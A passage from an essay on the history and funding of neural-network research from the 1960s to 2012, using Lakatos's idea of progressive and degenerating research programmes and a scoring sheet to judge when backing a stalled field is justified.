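Computers may have mattered as much as grants. Machines powerful enough for simulation were expensive, and ARPA's favoured centres had them. SRI did not get a digital computer for its neural-network work until June 1964, four years into the project. Until then, anyone there who wanted to try a new arrangement of units had to build it. Finding a way to train two layers takes many quick, easy trials, which hardware made of motors and magnetic cores does not allow.

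Neural networks had already lost their support in the United States, while money for AI in general was still growing, and James Lighthill's report of 1973 was a separate event despite the close dates. It appeared about seven years after the two Californian groups had left neural networks. Lighthill, a British mathematician, wrote it for Britain's Science Research Council as a verdict on British AI research as a whole, and he was especially critical of robotics. The cuts of the 1970s mostly hurt people in symbolic AI, including those who had moved there from neural networks, since ARPA cut Shakey's funding too.

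### Which explanation fits the dates

Widrow's group and SRI had left neural-network research three years before *Perceptrons* was published, and ARPA was already backing symbolic AI in the early 1960s. These dates do not support the claim, common by the late 1980s, that the book ended the field. Olazaran quotes a typical version, written by Cruz in 1988, in which the book was followed by an almost total shift of research money to symbolic AI.

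It is more plausible that Minsky's criticism sped up the decline and that the book then discouraged people from returning. He had published his main objections in 1961, and he and Rosenblatt had argued in public at conferences since the late 1950s. Minsky also advised SRI a couple of times. Early neural-network researchers confirmed to Olazaran that his arguments had an effect well before the book came out. Funding was one motive for the book. Papert later admitted to "some hostility" and said that he and Minsky had thought money was being wasted on misguided applications.

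Widrow thought the book was good mathematics about machines his group had already left behind. He, Rosen and Nilsson all gave the training problem as a main reason their work had stalled. People who abandon a subject have an interest in saying it had reached a dead end, and most of these interviews took place decades later. Memory certainly inflated some things. Minsky told Olazaran that there had been "maybe thousands" of neural-network projects in the early 1960s, but in 1969 he and Papert had written of perhaps a hundred groups. On the training problem, however, the interviews agree with the written record, since Hawkins described the problem in 1961, Rosenblatt in 1962 and Nilsson in 1965.

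Fashion also played a part. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers, saying that progress there was "barely discernible". This was a harsh judgement only three years after the convergence theorem, and both men supported the rival programme.

Olazaran puts more weight on such social causes. In the thesis, Olazaran describes the dispute as a contest for allies and resources, and denies that there was anything "necessarily compelling" in Minsky and Papert's criticism. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the official view, that neural networks had to be abandoned, was a product of symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy. This seems right about the step from "one layer is limited" to "give up on neural networks",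 which no theorem supported. It goes too far if it includes the theorems themselves, because nobody could have built a perceptron that got round the parity result, whatever they thought of Minsky. Papert (1988) also complained about the official history, but from the opposite side, writing that it gave him a part in a romantic story with "fairytale resonances".

The remaining possible explanation is inadequate hardware. In *The Perceptron Controversy*, Yuxi Liu blames technical limits to scaling, which backpropagation later removed. Readers discussing the essay disagreed about whether 1960s machines could have trained a useful network even with the right method. A computer engineer thought the cost would have been prohibitive. Another reader estimated that a machine with 10,000 magnetic-core weights, each updated 10,000 times a second, could have trained a well-known 1990s backgammon program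 in about a day. This rough estimate is for a machine nobody built and ignores the cost of the extra circuits, but it suggests that the missing training method was at least as serious an obstacle as the hardware.

Research most likely stalled first, because researchers had no way to train hidden layers. Better-funded symbolic AI then probably drew people away, and Minsky and Papert's criticism made staying harder to defend. It is much less clear how long the stall would have lasted if a few well-equipped groups had kept working on the problem.

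### Telling a proof from a missing method

An impossibility proof is permanent, but it applies only where its assumptions hold. Someone assessing neural networks in 1970 could have listed the assumptions of the connectedness theorem, which were a single layer of adjustable weights and association units that each cover a small part of the picture, and then checked whether the programme depended on them. Block wrote that year that Rosenblatt's side had always seen the simple perceptron as a "temporary handhold" and was more interested in networks with several layers and feedback. The 1962 book supports his account, so it was not an excuse invented after the proof appeared.

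The absence of a method is weaker evidence, and someone can find one at any time. It should count for more the harder people have looked. By 1966 three groups had spent several years working partly on the training problem, mostly without good computers. A fair judge would then have lowered the odds of success, but not to zero. Many missing methods are never found, so anyone who now thinks the answer was obviously within reach is relying on hindsight.

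What to fund also depends on the kind of obstacle. A bigger single-layer machine could not have overcome the limits that Minsky and Papert proved, and they had some reason to complain that people were asking for money to build one. A few researchers with access to a computer could have kept looking for a training rule for much less money. A funder in 1966 could have told the two kinds of proposal apart by asking each applicant how the work would help to train a second layer.

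## Testing whether a programme is progressing or degenerating

When a programme is stuck because it lacks a method, a backer needs to know whether it is still making progress. The backer can't tell by counting papers, because people can publish for decades about something that doesn't work.

The best-known test comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose main paper of 1970 is reprinted in the posthumous collection *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978). He thought that every theory faces some contrary evidence from the start, so scientists cannot simply drop a theory whenever an experiment goes against it. But he also wanted to say what is wrong with explaining every failure away.

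### Core, belt and plan

Lakatos divided a research programme into three parts. The hard core is the set of claims its members have decided not to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity. The protective belt is everything else they must assume to derive predictions from the core, such as the number of planets or the way the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, they change the belt rather than the core. The positive heuristic is their plan for developing the belt, including improvements they know it will need before any experiment requires them.

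Newton worked to such a plan. He began with one planet, treated as a point, moving around a fixed sun. His own third law ruled this out, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave them size, made them spin, and let them pull on one another. In Lakatos's account, he started to look anxiously at the observations only at that stage. He knew from the start that the early versions were false. A failed prediction early in a programme may therefore mean little. A written plan also gives a backer something to inspect before there are any results.

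Lakatos judged progress across a series of theories, each made by changing the protective belt while keeping what its predecessor got right. The series makes theoretical progress if each new version predicts some fact that nobody had reason to expect. It also makes empirical progress if observations confirm some of these predictions. A programme is progressive if it makes both kinds of progress and degenerating otherwise. Lakatos required new predictions at every step but only occasional confirmations, so a good programme could go through a long run of failures.

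When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where to look, and observers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet. This proposal looked as reasonable in theory as the first, but they never found the planet.

Lakatos's favourite example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially advanced society, and when it happened in Russia, they explained it after the fact. Lakatos had been a Stalinist activist in Hungary before he turned against communism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) notes that he wanted a criterion that would classify Soviet Marxism as unscientific. His motive is a reason to test the criterion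 on cases he did not choose, though it doesn't make the criterion wrong.

### What counts as a new fact

A fact is novel, under the simplest definition, if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to argue that the comets seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single comet, and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. It did, after both men had died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also compares a programme with its rivals, since a programme earns no credit for predicting what every other programme, or common knowledge, already leads people to expect.

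Judging novelty by date excludes some evidence that physicists value highly. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades before Einstein's theory of gravity explained it. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar therefore proposed that a fact is novel if the theory's author did not use it to build the theory. By this definition, Mercury's orbit can count in favour of Einstein's theory.

John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes had objected that timing should not matter at all, because the logical relation between a theory and a fact is the same whichever came first. They were right about a finished theory, but people adjust theories while they build them. Take a formula with five adjustable numbers:

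y = a + bx + cx² + dx³ + ex⁴.

The curve y = a + bx + cx² + dx³ + ex⁴ can be made to pass through any five measurements taken at different values of x by choosing the five numbers a to e. A perfect fit to five points is therefore not evidence that the formula is right. A sixth point that falls on the curve is evidence, even if it was measured a century ago, as long as nobody used it to choose the five numbers.

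Zahar's definition captures this better, but an outsider can check a date much more easily than what a theorist had in mind. It seems sensible for a funder to give most weight to dated predictions, and to accept older facts when notebooks or drafts show that they weren't used to build the theory.

Lakatos stretched the idea of novelty further. Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom implied a formula that Johann Balmer had already found for the wavelengths of light hydrogen gives off. Lakatos argued that Bohr had still predicted a new fact, about energy levels inside the atom, and that people may recognise such novelty only after many years. He also advised sheltering a young programme for a while if it would count as progressive without its powerful rival. This is good advice for judging neglected work, which will nearly always have fewer results than a well-funded rival. But his broader view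 of novelty makes it easier for supporters to present old results as new ones.

### Prout's hypothesis and the weight of chlorine

Lakatos tried out his account on a hypothesis that William Prout, an Edinburgh physician, published anonymously in 1815. Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers on a scale where hydrogen is 1. The programme rested on the idea that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms.

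Chlorine was the best-known problem, because its atomic weight is about 35.45. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and tried to improve purification methods. According to Lakatos, they showed that one accepted method after another was faulty, but some elements still did not fit. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas gave up and declared the hypothesis baseless. Jean Charles Galissard de Marignac immediately replied that Stas's measurements were excellent, but that imperfect methods might still explain the discrepancies.

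The physicist James Clerk Maxwell sided with Stas in 1871, arguing that if some hydrogen molecules were slightly heavier than others, they could be separated, but nobody had managed to separate them. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. This was close to the truth, but the detailed theories he built on it proved false and led to no new facts.

After 1910 Ernest Rutherford, Frederick Soddy and their colleagues developed the idea that one element can have atoms of different weights, now called isotopes. Natural chlorine is about 75.8% chlorine-35, whose atoms weigh 34.969, and 24.2% chlorine-37, whose atoms weigh 36.966. The average is

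0.758 × 34.969 + 0.242 × 36.966 ≈ 26.507 + 8.946 = 35.453.

The isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so chemical purification left them mixed. Better chemical methods only made the awkward figure more precise. Soddy compared the life's work of the chemists to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

Prout was only partly right. Thirty-five hydrogen atoms would weigh about 35.27 atomic mass units, more than one atom of chlorine-35. The chlorine nucleus contains neutrons as well as the protons found in hydrogen, and nuclei lose a little mass when their parts bind together. But the idea that atoms are built from a whole number of nearly equal parts survived.

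Lakatos concluded that there was never a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme, but this is much easier to say after the discovery of isotopes. In 1909 a fair judge would have seen useful improvements in purification, no solution for chlorine after more than ninety years, and some bold theories from Crookes that had come to nothing. By Lakatos's definitions the recent record was degenerating, and it would have looked much the same if Prout had been completely wrong.

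Lakatos also made the history neater than it was. In his main text, he wrote that Prout knew about the exceptions and blamed impurities, but he admitted in a footnote that Prout denied there were any exceptions and insisted that chlorine weighed exactly 36. Lakatos did this openly, and said that even a programme's content is often clear only with hindsight. A funder cannot reconstruct a programme in hindsight, so it has to judge the claims that the programme's members had written down by the date of the judgement.

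The discovery of isotopes rescued Prout's programme, but it came from a different one, the study of radioactivity. Lakatos called the rescue a side-result of progress there. Denying funding to Prout's followers in 1909 would therefore probably have delayed the discovery very little.

### The missing time limit

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and a friend of Lakatos, objected that a programme which seems to be degenerating may be about to begin a long advance. He argued that unless Lakatos set a time limit, no one could use his standards to decide when to abandon a programme, and they were only "verbal ornaments". Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, similarly argued that the criteria must be usable at the time.

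Lakatos replied that his critics had confused judging a programme's record with telling people what to do. He thought scientists could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they did not deny its poor record. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game," he wrote, and irrational only to deceive oneself about the risk. He said that both sides' records must be public at all times, that journal editors should refuse papers that merely explain failures away, and that research foundations should refuse to fund such work.

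This answers Feyerabend for individual scientists, but it leaves funders with much the same difficulty. If foundations and editors all refuse a programme, people can continue it only in private. A theorist with a secure job may manage that, but a programme that needs a laboratory will close. Those who refused have therefore decided when it ends, and Lakatos did not say when that should be. He conceded that such decisions require common sense and may be controversial.

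A backer can do without a fixed deadline by letting the odds fall gradually. Suppose that a sound programme has a 30% chance of a confirmed new prediction in any five-year period, and a hopeless one has a 5% chance of a lucky hit (these figures are invented). A backer begins with even odds and then sees no confirmed predictions for twenty years. The chance that the programme is sound is now

0.7⁴ ÷ (0.7⁴ + 0.95⁴) ≈ 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.81) ≈ 23%.

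If the programme is so understaffed that even a sound version would have only a 10% chance in each period, the same twenty years leave the figure at about 45%. A lack of results is therefore weaker evidence against an understaffed programme than against a well-staffed one. In both cases, the backer can compare the new odds with the cost of carrying on.

Lakatos would have disliked this calculation, because he agreed with the philosopher Karl Popper that the probability of any scientific theory is zero. But a funder needs to estimate the chance that the work will succeed, and work can succeed without anyone proving a universal law.

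### Judging by the rate of solving problems

Laudan's test favours whichever line of work is currently solving problems fastest. The work doesn't have to produce new facts, since a fresh solution to an old problem counts, and so does removing a contradiction between two accepted theories. *Frameworks* (2020), a set of university lecture slides, calls Laudan's and Lakatos's views fairly similar and prefers Laudan's, although Lakatos's is more famous. Laudan's test is more practical for theoretical work, which can solve problems long before anyone can test its predictions.

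Judging programmes only by total output is unfair to neglected ones. If 200 researchers in one programme solve 20 problems in five years while 5 researchers in another solve 2, the large programme is ten times as fast, but the small one solves four times as many problems per person. Output per person is a fairer comparison, though it can overstate the progress of a small group that started with the easiest problems, and two successes might be luck.

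General relativity's thirty quiet years are a good reason to account for effort when comparing programmes' progress. But even a fair measure of progress is only one piece of evidence, given Fischer's and Shaw's doubts about predicting the success of basic research. A backer should write down the programme's record in enough detail for someone else to dispute it.

### A scoring sheet

The sheet below has four entries. It should also include a date and the number of person-years spent, so that readers can compare programmes fairly. The right-hand column shows the entries for Prout's programme in 1909.

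| Entry | What to record | Prout's programme in 1909 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions made in advance | Each prediction, its date, and what result would count as a failure | Pure elements will have whole-number weights. Crookes's theories about how atoms differ. |
| Predictions confirmed | Who confirmed it, and whether rivals had expected the same result | Several purification methods did prove faulty. Chlorine still did not fit, and Crookes's theories led to no new facts. |
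| Repairs made only after failures | The failure, the change, and any new prediction that followed | Blaming impurities, which led to better methods. Calling some weights averages, which had so far led nowhere. |
| Problems solved that outsiders cared about | The problem, and evidence that outsiders wanted it solved beforehand | Better purification, which was useful to chemists who rejected the hypothesis. |

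Adding up the entries would be a mistake, because one surprising prediction that comes true can count for more than fifty safe ones, and there is no agreed way to weigh a solved problem against a failed prediction.

Researchers can game each entry. The easiest way to inflate the list of advance predictions is to make many, or make them vague, and later mention only the ones that worked. A prediction that "interest in this approach will grow" is nearly impossible to refute. Depositing the full list with someone outside the programme prevents quiet deletions. Asking rivals to estimate the likelihood of each result will expose the safe predictions.

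Lakatos noticed that people can attach an unrelated hypothesis to a theory and claim the hypothesis's success as the theory's own, so he required new assumptions to fit the programme's plan. One way to check is to ask whether the prediction would still follow without the programme's hard core. Weak statistical predictions are another problem. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whom Lakatos cites, pointed out that better experiments make a physical theory's test harder to pass, but often make a psychological theory's test easier. When a physicist predicts a number, finer instruments leave less room for error, but a psychologist may predict only that one group will score higher than another. With enough subjects, almost any two groups differ measurably, so a guess about the direction is right about half the time. This matters for parapsychology, whose claims rest on small statistical differences.

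Supporters can hide a repair by saying they had always planned it, or can make a claim so loose that it no longer needs repairing. For example, a follower of Prout could have changed the unit from one hydrogen atom to a quarter of one. Chlorine would then have been only 0.05 away from an allowed value, but every possible weight would have been within 0.125 of an allowed value, so the rule would have excluded very little. Opponents can cheat too, by listing planned improvements like Newton's as desperate patches. A dated plan protects both sides by showing which changes were planned in advance.

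Supporters can abuse the last entry by choosing friendly outsiders or by redefining a problem until their result solves it. It is safer to use problems that other fields published before the programme claimed to solve them. Critics can abuse the entry by crediting someone else, as they could have done when Widrow's training rule, which came from neural network research, became standard in telephone engineering. The entry also favours work with early uses over basic research whose uses come late, so a low score here should count for less when a programme is young.

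## Applying the test to neural networks, 1974 to 2012

Neural networks went in and out of favour several times, so they are a good case for testing the scoring sheet at more than one date. In 1966 nobody knew how to train a network's hidden layers. By 1986 researchers had a method, and the US Department of Defense was about to start a new grant programme. By 2000 much of the field had moved to other techniques, but in 2012 a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

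### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation replaces the perceptron's all-or-nothing units with units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z, the weighted sum of their inputs, increases. A common choice is the sigmoid function:

σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Its slope is σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), which is cheap to calculate because the network has already worked out σ(z).

The smallest network that needs the method has one input x, one hidden unit with output h, and one output unit with output y. The weight w connects the input to the hidden unit, and v connects the hidden unit to the output:

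h = σ(wx) and y = σ(vh).

If the correct answer is t, the error is E = ½(t − y)². A change in w alters h, which alters y, which alters E. By the chain rule of calculus, the effect of w on E is the product of the effects at each step:

dE/dw = −(t − y) × y(1 − y) × v × h(1 − h) × x.

Suppose that x = 1, t = 1, w = 0.5 and v = 1. One update of w goes like this:

1. Run the network forwards. This gives h = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.6225 and y = σ(0.6225) ≈ 0.6508, so the error is about 0.0610.
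2. Calculate the output unit's error signal, (t − y) × y(1 − y) ≈ 0.3492 × 0.2273 ≈ 0.0794.
3. Pass the signal back through v and multiply it by the hidden unit's slope: 0.0794 × 1 × 0.2350 ≈ 0.0187.
4. Multiply by the input and by a step size, here 1, and add the result to w, which rises from 0.5 to 0.5187.

With the new weight, y is about 0.6518 and the error is about 0.0606. The improvement is tiny, but training repeats this kind of step many thousands of times, across all the weights and examples.

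In a larger network, a hidden unit usually feeds several output units. Its error signal is then the sum of theirs, each multiplied by the connecting weight, before step 3 applies the slope. Widrow's group had lacked this way of calculating a hidden unit's error signal. It is also fast, because one backward sweep gives the right direction for every weight, whereas testing small changes to each weight separately would take a new run of the network for each one.

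Backpropagation has no guarantee like the perceptron convergence theorem. It stops when no small change reduces the error, even if a much better set of weights exists.

Several people found the method separately. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the backward calculation in 1970 in a thesis on rounding errors, which had nothing to do with neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard University and later applied it to neural networks. Yann LeCun, then a student in Paris, published a related procedure in 1985. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version that caught on, in *Nature*. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits their paper with popularising the idea, not with discovering it.

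The missing method had therefore existed in some form for more than a decade before most people who needed it heard of it. A funder in 1975 could have helped by paying someone to search other fields for ways to calculate derivatives, though that search is easier to think of now that we know what it would have found.

### What the revival achieved

NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, was one of the best-known early successes. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes how it took seven letters at a time as input and predicted the sound of the middle one. It had 203 inputs, 80 hidden units, 18,629 adjustable weights and thresholds, and 26 outputs for features of the sound, such as whether the voice is used.

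They first trained it on 1,024 words transcribed from a child's speech. Its output was babble at first, became understandable after ten passes through the text, and had 95% of the sounds correct after fifty. On 439 other words from the same child that it had not trained on, it got 78% of the sounds right.

A second experiment showed how much the hidden layer contributed. On the 1,000 most common English words, a network without hidden units reached at most 82%, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98%. The larger network then scored 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words without more training, and 90% after five passes through it.

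NETtalk was good evidence that hidden layers could learn something useful from examples, which nobody had been able to show in 1966. It was not a better product than DECtalk, a commercial machine that pronounced text using rules and a table of exceptions, and which Sejnowski and Rosenberg used to play their network's output aloud. If errors are independent, getting 90% of sounds right means that a seven-letter word comes out entirely correct less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 48%).

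Reading handwritten digits was a more practical problem. LeCun moved to Bell Laboratories in 1988 after a year with Hinton in Toronto. In 1989 he and his colleagues trained a network of about 1,000 units on 7,291 small images of digits from postal codes. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so it had fewer than 10,000 weights to learn. Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1* reports that training took three days on a Sun workstation. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, a history of AI in the 1990s, a successor went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996.

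In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself until it was nearly as good as the best human players.

Funders had begun to return before most of these results. Sejnowski and Rosenberg thanked twelve of them in 1987, including the Office of Naval Research, several private foundations and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had supported symbolic AI in the 1960s under an earlier name. Soon afterwards, a report DARPA had commissioned from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recommended increased funding for eight years. DARPA was more cautious and offered two years of "seed" grants, The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported at the time. Much of the money was for comparing neural networks with an established statistical method on speed, accuracy and cost, in tasks such as identifying sonar signals and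 recognising speech. This was a sensible way to fund a revived programme because it would also produce evidence about its rivals.

### The prediction that networks would not scale

In 1988 Minsky and Papert published an expanded edition of *Perceptrons*. They predicted that the new networks' success on small problems would not carry over to large ones. Liu calls this their "anti-scaling hypothesis".

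It was reasonable to doubt that backpropagation would scale to large networks. Researchers had tested it mostly on small problems, and even NETtalk took a few days to train. If training time is proportional to both the number of weights and the number of examples, a network a hundred times larger, with a hundred times as many examples, takes 10,000 times as long to train. A three-day run would become one of about eighty years on the same computer.

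Small networks can also succeed in ways that are useless for large ones. For example, a unit can check whether a row of lights is symmetrical about its middle by giving the two lights in each mirror-image pair equal and opposite weights, so that a symmetrical row adds up to zero. But differences in separate pairs might cancel out, and the simplest way to prevent this is to double the weights from one pair to the next: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. That works for three pairs, but with fifty, the largest weight would be about 560 trillion times the smallest, and the network would have to learn it very precisely.

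Giving each pair two hidden units of its own avoids the problem, so the example does not prove that networks can't scale. It was unclear whether training would find that arrangement. NETtalk was mild evidence that it might, since it learned faster and scored higher as Sejnowski and Rosenberg added hidden units. A careful reader in 1988 could have accepted the warning and still wanted the test funded.

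### The second decline

By the late 1990s researchers were increasingly choosing support vector machines over neural networks. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Its training problem has a single best solution, which standard methods find reliably, and researchers had theory for estimating its errors on new data. Neural networks offered neither advantage. Training the same network twice from different random weights would give two different results.

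It is less clear how much this mattered in practice. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already found that NETtalk ended up with completely different weights each time it was trained but performed about equally well.

Neural-network researchers had trouble publishing. In 2000, the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems, a leading conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, and papers with "support vector machines" were more likely. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt recalled this in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper from Microsoft Research. This correlation doesn't prove prejudice, because the neural-network papers may have been weaker on average, but it is better evidence than one researcher's memory of a rejection.

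Simard and his colleagues thought the subject had slowed because people believed that training required "arcane black magic". They set out to show that a simple convolutional network was enough. They tested one on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits and 10,000 test images. The network misclassified 0.4% of the test images, which they believed was the best result so far, compared with 0.6% for the best support vector machine in their comparison.

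This victory was narrower than it looks. The network scored 0.4% after training on extra images, distorted as if the writer's hand had wobbled, which the support vector machine had not been given. With simpler distortions like those used for the support vector machine, the network also scored 0.6%. The gap between 0.4% and 0.6% is only about twenty images out of 10,000. A fair judge in 2003 would have called the two methods roughly equal on digits and noted that the network had gained a lot from more varied data.

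The general decline of AI complicates any claim that neural networks suffered special neglect. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999, according to Communications of the ACM, mostly because expert systems, the commercial products of symbolic AI, had disappointed their buyers. Money for all AI research became harder to get. Neural networks were also losing out partly to methods based on probability, which were solving real problems. IBM's speech recognition, for example, learned from huge collections of text how likely one word was to follow another.

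### CIFAR's programme

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a largely publicly funded body that supports groups of researchers in different places, had backed Hinton since the 1980s. He told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme on neural networks and learning, now called Learning in Machines & Brains, whose members included Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal.

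CIFAR's funding was modest. A later newspaper account put it at about $10 million over ten years, or about $1 million a year for the whole group, but that figure is unconfirmed and may not cover everything CIFAR spent. According to the same account, Mel Silverman, who recommended the programme, met about fifteen researchers in Vancouver at a time when most computer scientists thought their idea was crazy. Silverman was a physician and, like the microbiologists who took up Marshall's theory of ulcers, had no stake in the dominant approach.

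Organisations other than CIFAR also paid for work on neural networks. Microsoft employed Simard and his colleagues, and Communications of the ACM also mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland. CIFAR's particular contribution was probably to keep a scattered group of researchers in contact for years without requiring quick results. Nobody knows how much later neural networks would have succeeded without it.

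Hinton advises young researchers to look for something that everyone else is doing wrong, and not to give up on it "until you understand why you are wrong". This worked for him, but plenty of people who failed must have followed the same rule.

### Labelled images and graphics processors

A network with millions of weights can memorise a few thousand examples. To learn features that also work on new images, it needs far more data, and for most of the 1990s and 2000s nobody had a large enough collection of labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced one, ImageNet, in 2009. They collected millions of pictures from the internet and paid online workers to check what was in them.

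Graphics processors made it practical to train on so many images. Manufacturers designed them for video games, which require the same simple arithmetic for many points on the screen at once. Neural networks require similar computation, because each layer consists mostly of multiplications and additions that don't depend on one another.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton brought the two together in the annual ImageNet contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples, and an answer counted as correct if any of the program's five guesses was right. The Toronto group's convolutional network had about 60 million weights and 650,000 units, and training took five to six days on two graphics cards. Their entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They got this figure by averaging several networks,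 but a single network, with an error rate of about 18%, would still have won easily.

The network had about 6,000 times as many weights as LeCun's 1989 digit reader, so the result also disproved the prediction that backpropagation would work only on small problems. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield (Do).

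### Was hardware the obstacle all along?

Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) has a section titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" If he is right, the programme needed faster computers more than grants or open-minded reviewers. Liu disagrees about the early period, estimating that NETtalk required about 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, which a 1960s computer could have done in weeks.

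The published details make it possible to check this. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts about two operations per weight for one forward run. Working backwards and updating the weights costs roughly twice as much again, which makes six per weight. For the dictionary experiment, a network with 120 hidden units has about 27,800 weights and thresholds. Five passes through 20,012 words, at an assumed seven letters per word, come to about 700,000 letters. The total is

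6 × 27,800 × 700,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹¹ operations.

The experiment with the child's speech was smaller. Fifty passes through 1,024 words, at about five letters per word including the gap, come to 256,000 letters, and

6 × 18,629 × 256,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ operations.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also reported that their VAX computer processed about two letters a second with a network of 10,000 weights, which is 6 × 10,000 × 2 = 120,000 operations a second. At that rate the smaller experiment would take 2.8 days, and they wrote that it took "a few days". So Liu's figure seems about right.

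The time needed in the 1960s depends enormously on the machine:

| Computer | Rough speed, operations per second | Time for 10¹¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines, 1959 to 1962 | 100 | 32 years |
| Large scientific machine, about 1960 | 100,000 | 12 days |
| The fastest machine, mid-1960s | 1,000,000 | 28 hours |

The speed figures for the small machines come from *Computer performance by orders of magnitude*, a reference list that gives about 70 operations a second for the IBM 1620 and 130 for the PDP-4. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as an operation. A programmer could also have cut the work several-fold by skipping inputs that are off, since only seven of NETtalk's 203 inputs are on at any moment.

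The whole project would have taken longer, because the successful run is usually the last of many. If finding a good design took fifty attempts, the twelve days would become more than a year and a half on a machine that dozens of other people wanted to use. Memory was also a problem. A typical large computer of 1960 had room for about 33,000 numbers. NETtalk needs a weight and a running average for each of its 18,629 connections and thresholds, or about 37,000 numbers, before counting the program and the words. Somebody would also have had to put thousands of words and their pronunciations on punched cards.

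Engineers have raised the more basic objection that a conventional program reuses a few instructions and needs little memory, while a neural network has to fetch its weights again for every answer. When memory was expensive, conventional programs were much better for controlling a factory or calculating a payroll. On this view, a working NETtalk in 1965 would have been a curiosity. It probably would have had little commercial value, but a network that learned to pronounce English would have been very useful to a programme whose critics doubted that hidden layers could learn anything.

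Computers may have mattered in a less direct way. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, attributes the long gap to the use of all-or-nothing units, which were attractive because they need no multiplication. He says smooth units became practical only when workstations could do fast floating-point arithmetic. This fits the dates in the 1980s, but Widrow's rule of 1960 already relied on smooth changes and ran on much less powerful machines.

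Better methods also account for part of the later progress. For his essay *Deep Neural Nets*, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader on a laptop 33 years later. Training took about 90 seconds instead of three days. When he added modern training techniques but kept the original images, test errors fell from around 80 to around 30. Some of those techniques would have run on the original workstation, but people discovered them by running far more experiments than anyone could have run then.

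The 2012 result was much more clearly beyond the reach of earlier hardware. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, assuming they ran at about a third of their maximum speed. The large machine of 1960 would have needed around 160,000 years. Hardware was a decisive obstacle to the result that finally convinced the field, but only a moderate one to the demonstrations that revived the programme in the 1980s. A funder in the 1960s could have paid for such a demonstration if somebody had known the method.

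### The scoring sheet at four dates

There is no reliable count of the person-years spent for any of these dates. The other entries below use only what people could have known at the end of each year.

| Entry | 1970 | 1988 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions made in advance | Networks with several trained layers will overcome the limits of one layer | Backpropagation will work on larger problems. Minsky and Papert predict that it won't. | The same, still untested on anything very large | More layers, data and computing power will keep reducing errors |
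| Predictions confirmed | None about several trained layers | Hidden layers can learn: 98% against 82% in NETtalk | Larger networks read handwriting and play backgammon well | Large networks trained on graphics processors set a new record on MNIST, with 0.35% errors |
| Repairs made only after failures | Few. Rosenblatt had planned for more layers in 1962. | Smooth units replaced threshold units, and new results followed | Many training tricks that outsiders found hard to copy | Training one layer at a time, from 2006, which revived work on deeper networks |
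| Problems solved that outsiders cared about | Adaptive filters for telephone lines | Little yet. Commercial machines already pronounced text. | Reading cheques | Reading cheques, with promising results in speech recognition |

By 1970 the programme had gone several years without progress on a training method, and by Lakatos's definitions it was probably degenerating. The sheet would have supported only small grants for that search at the time, and a funder who gave nothing would have been harsh but not foolish.

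The case for funding neural networks was easy to make in 1988. The programme had overcome the obstacle that stopped it in the 1960s, and its supporters and critics had made opposite predictions that funded research could test. DARPA reached much the same conclusion.

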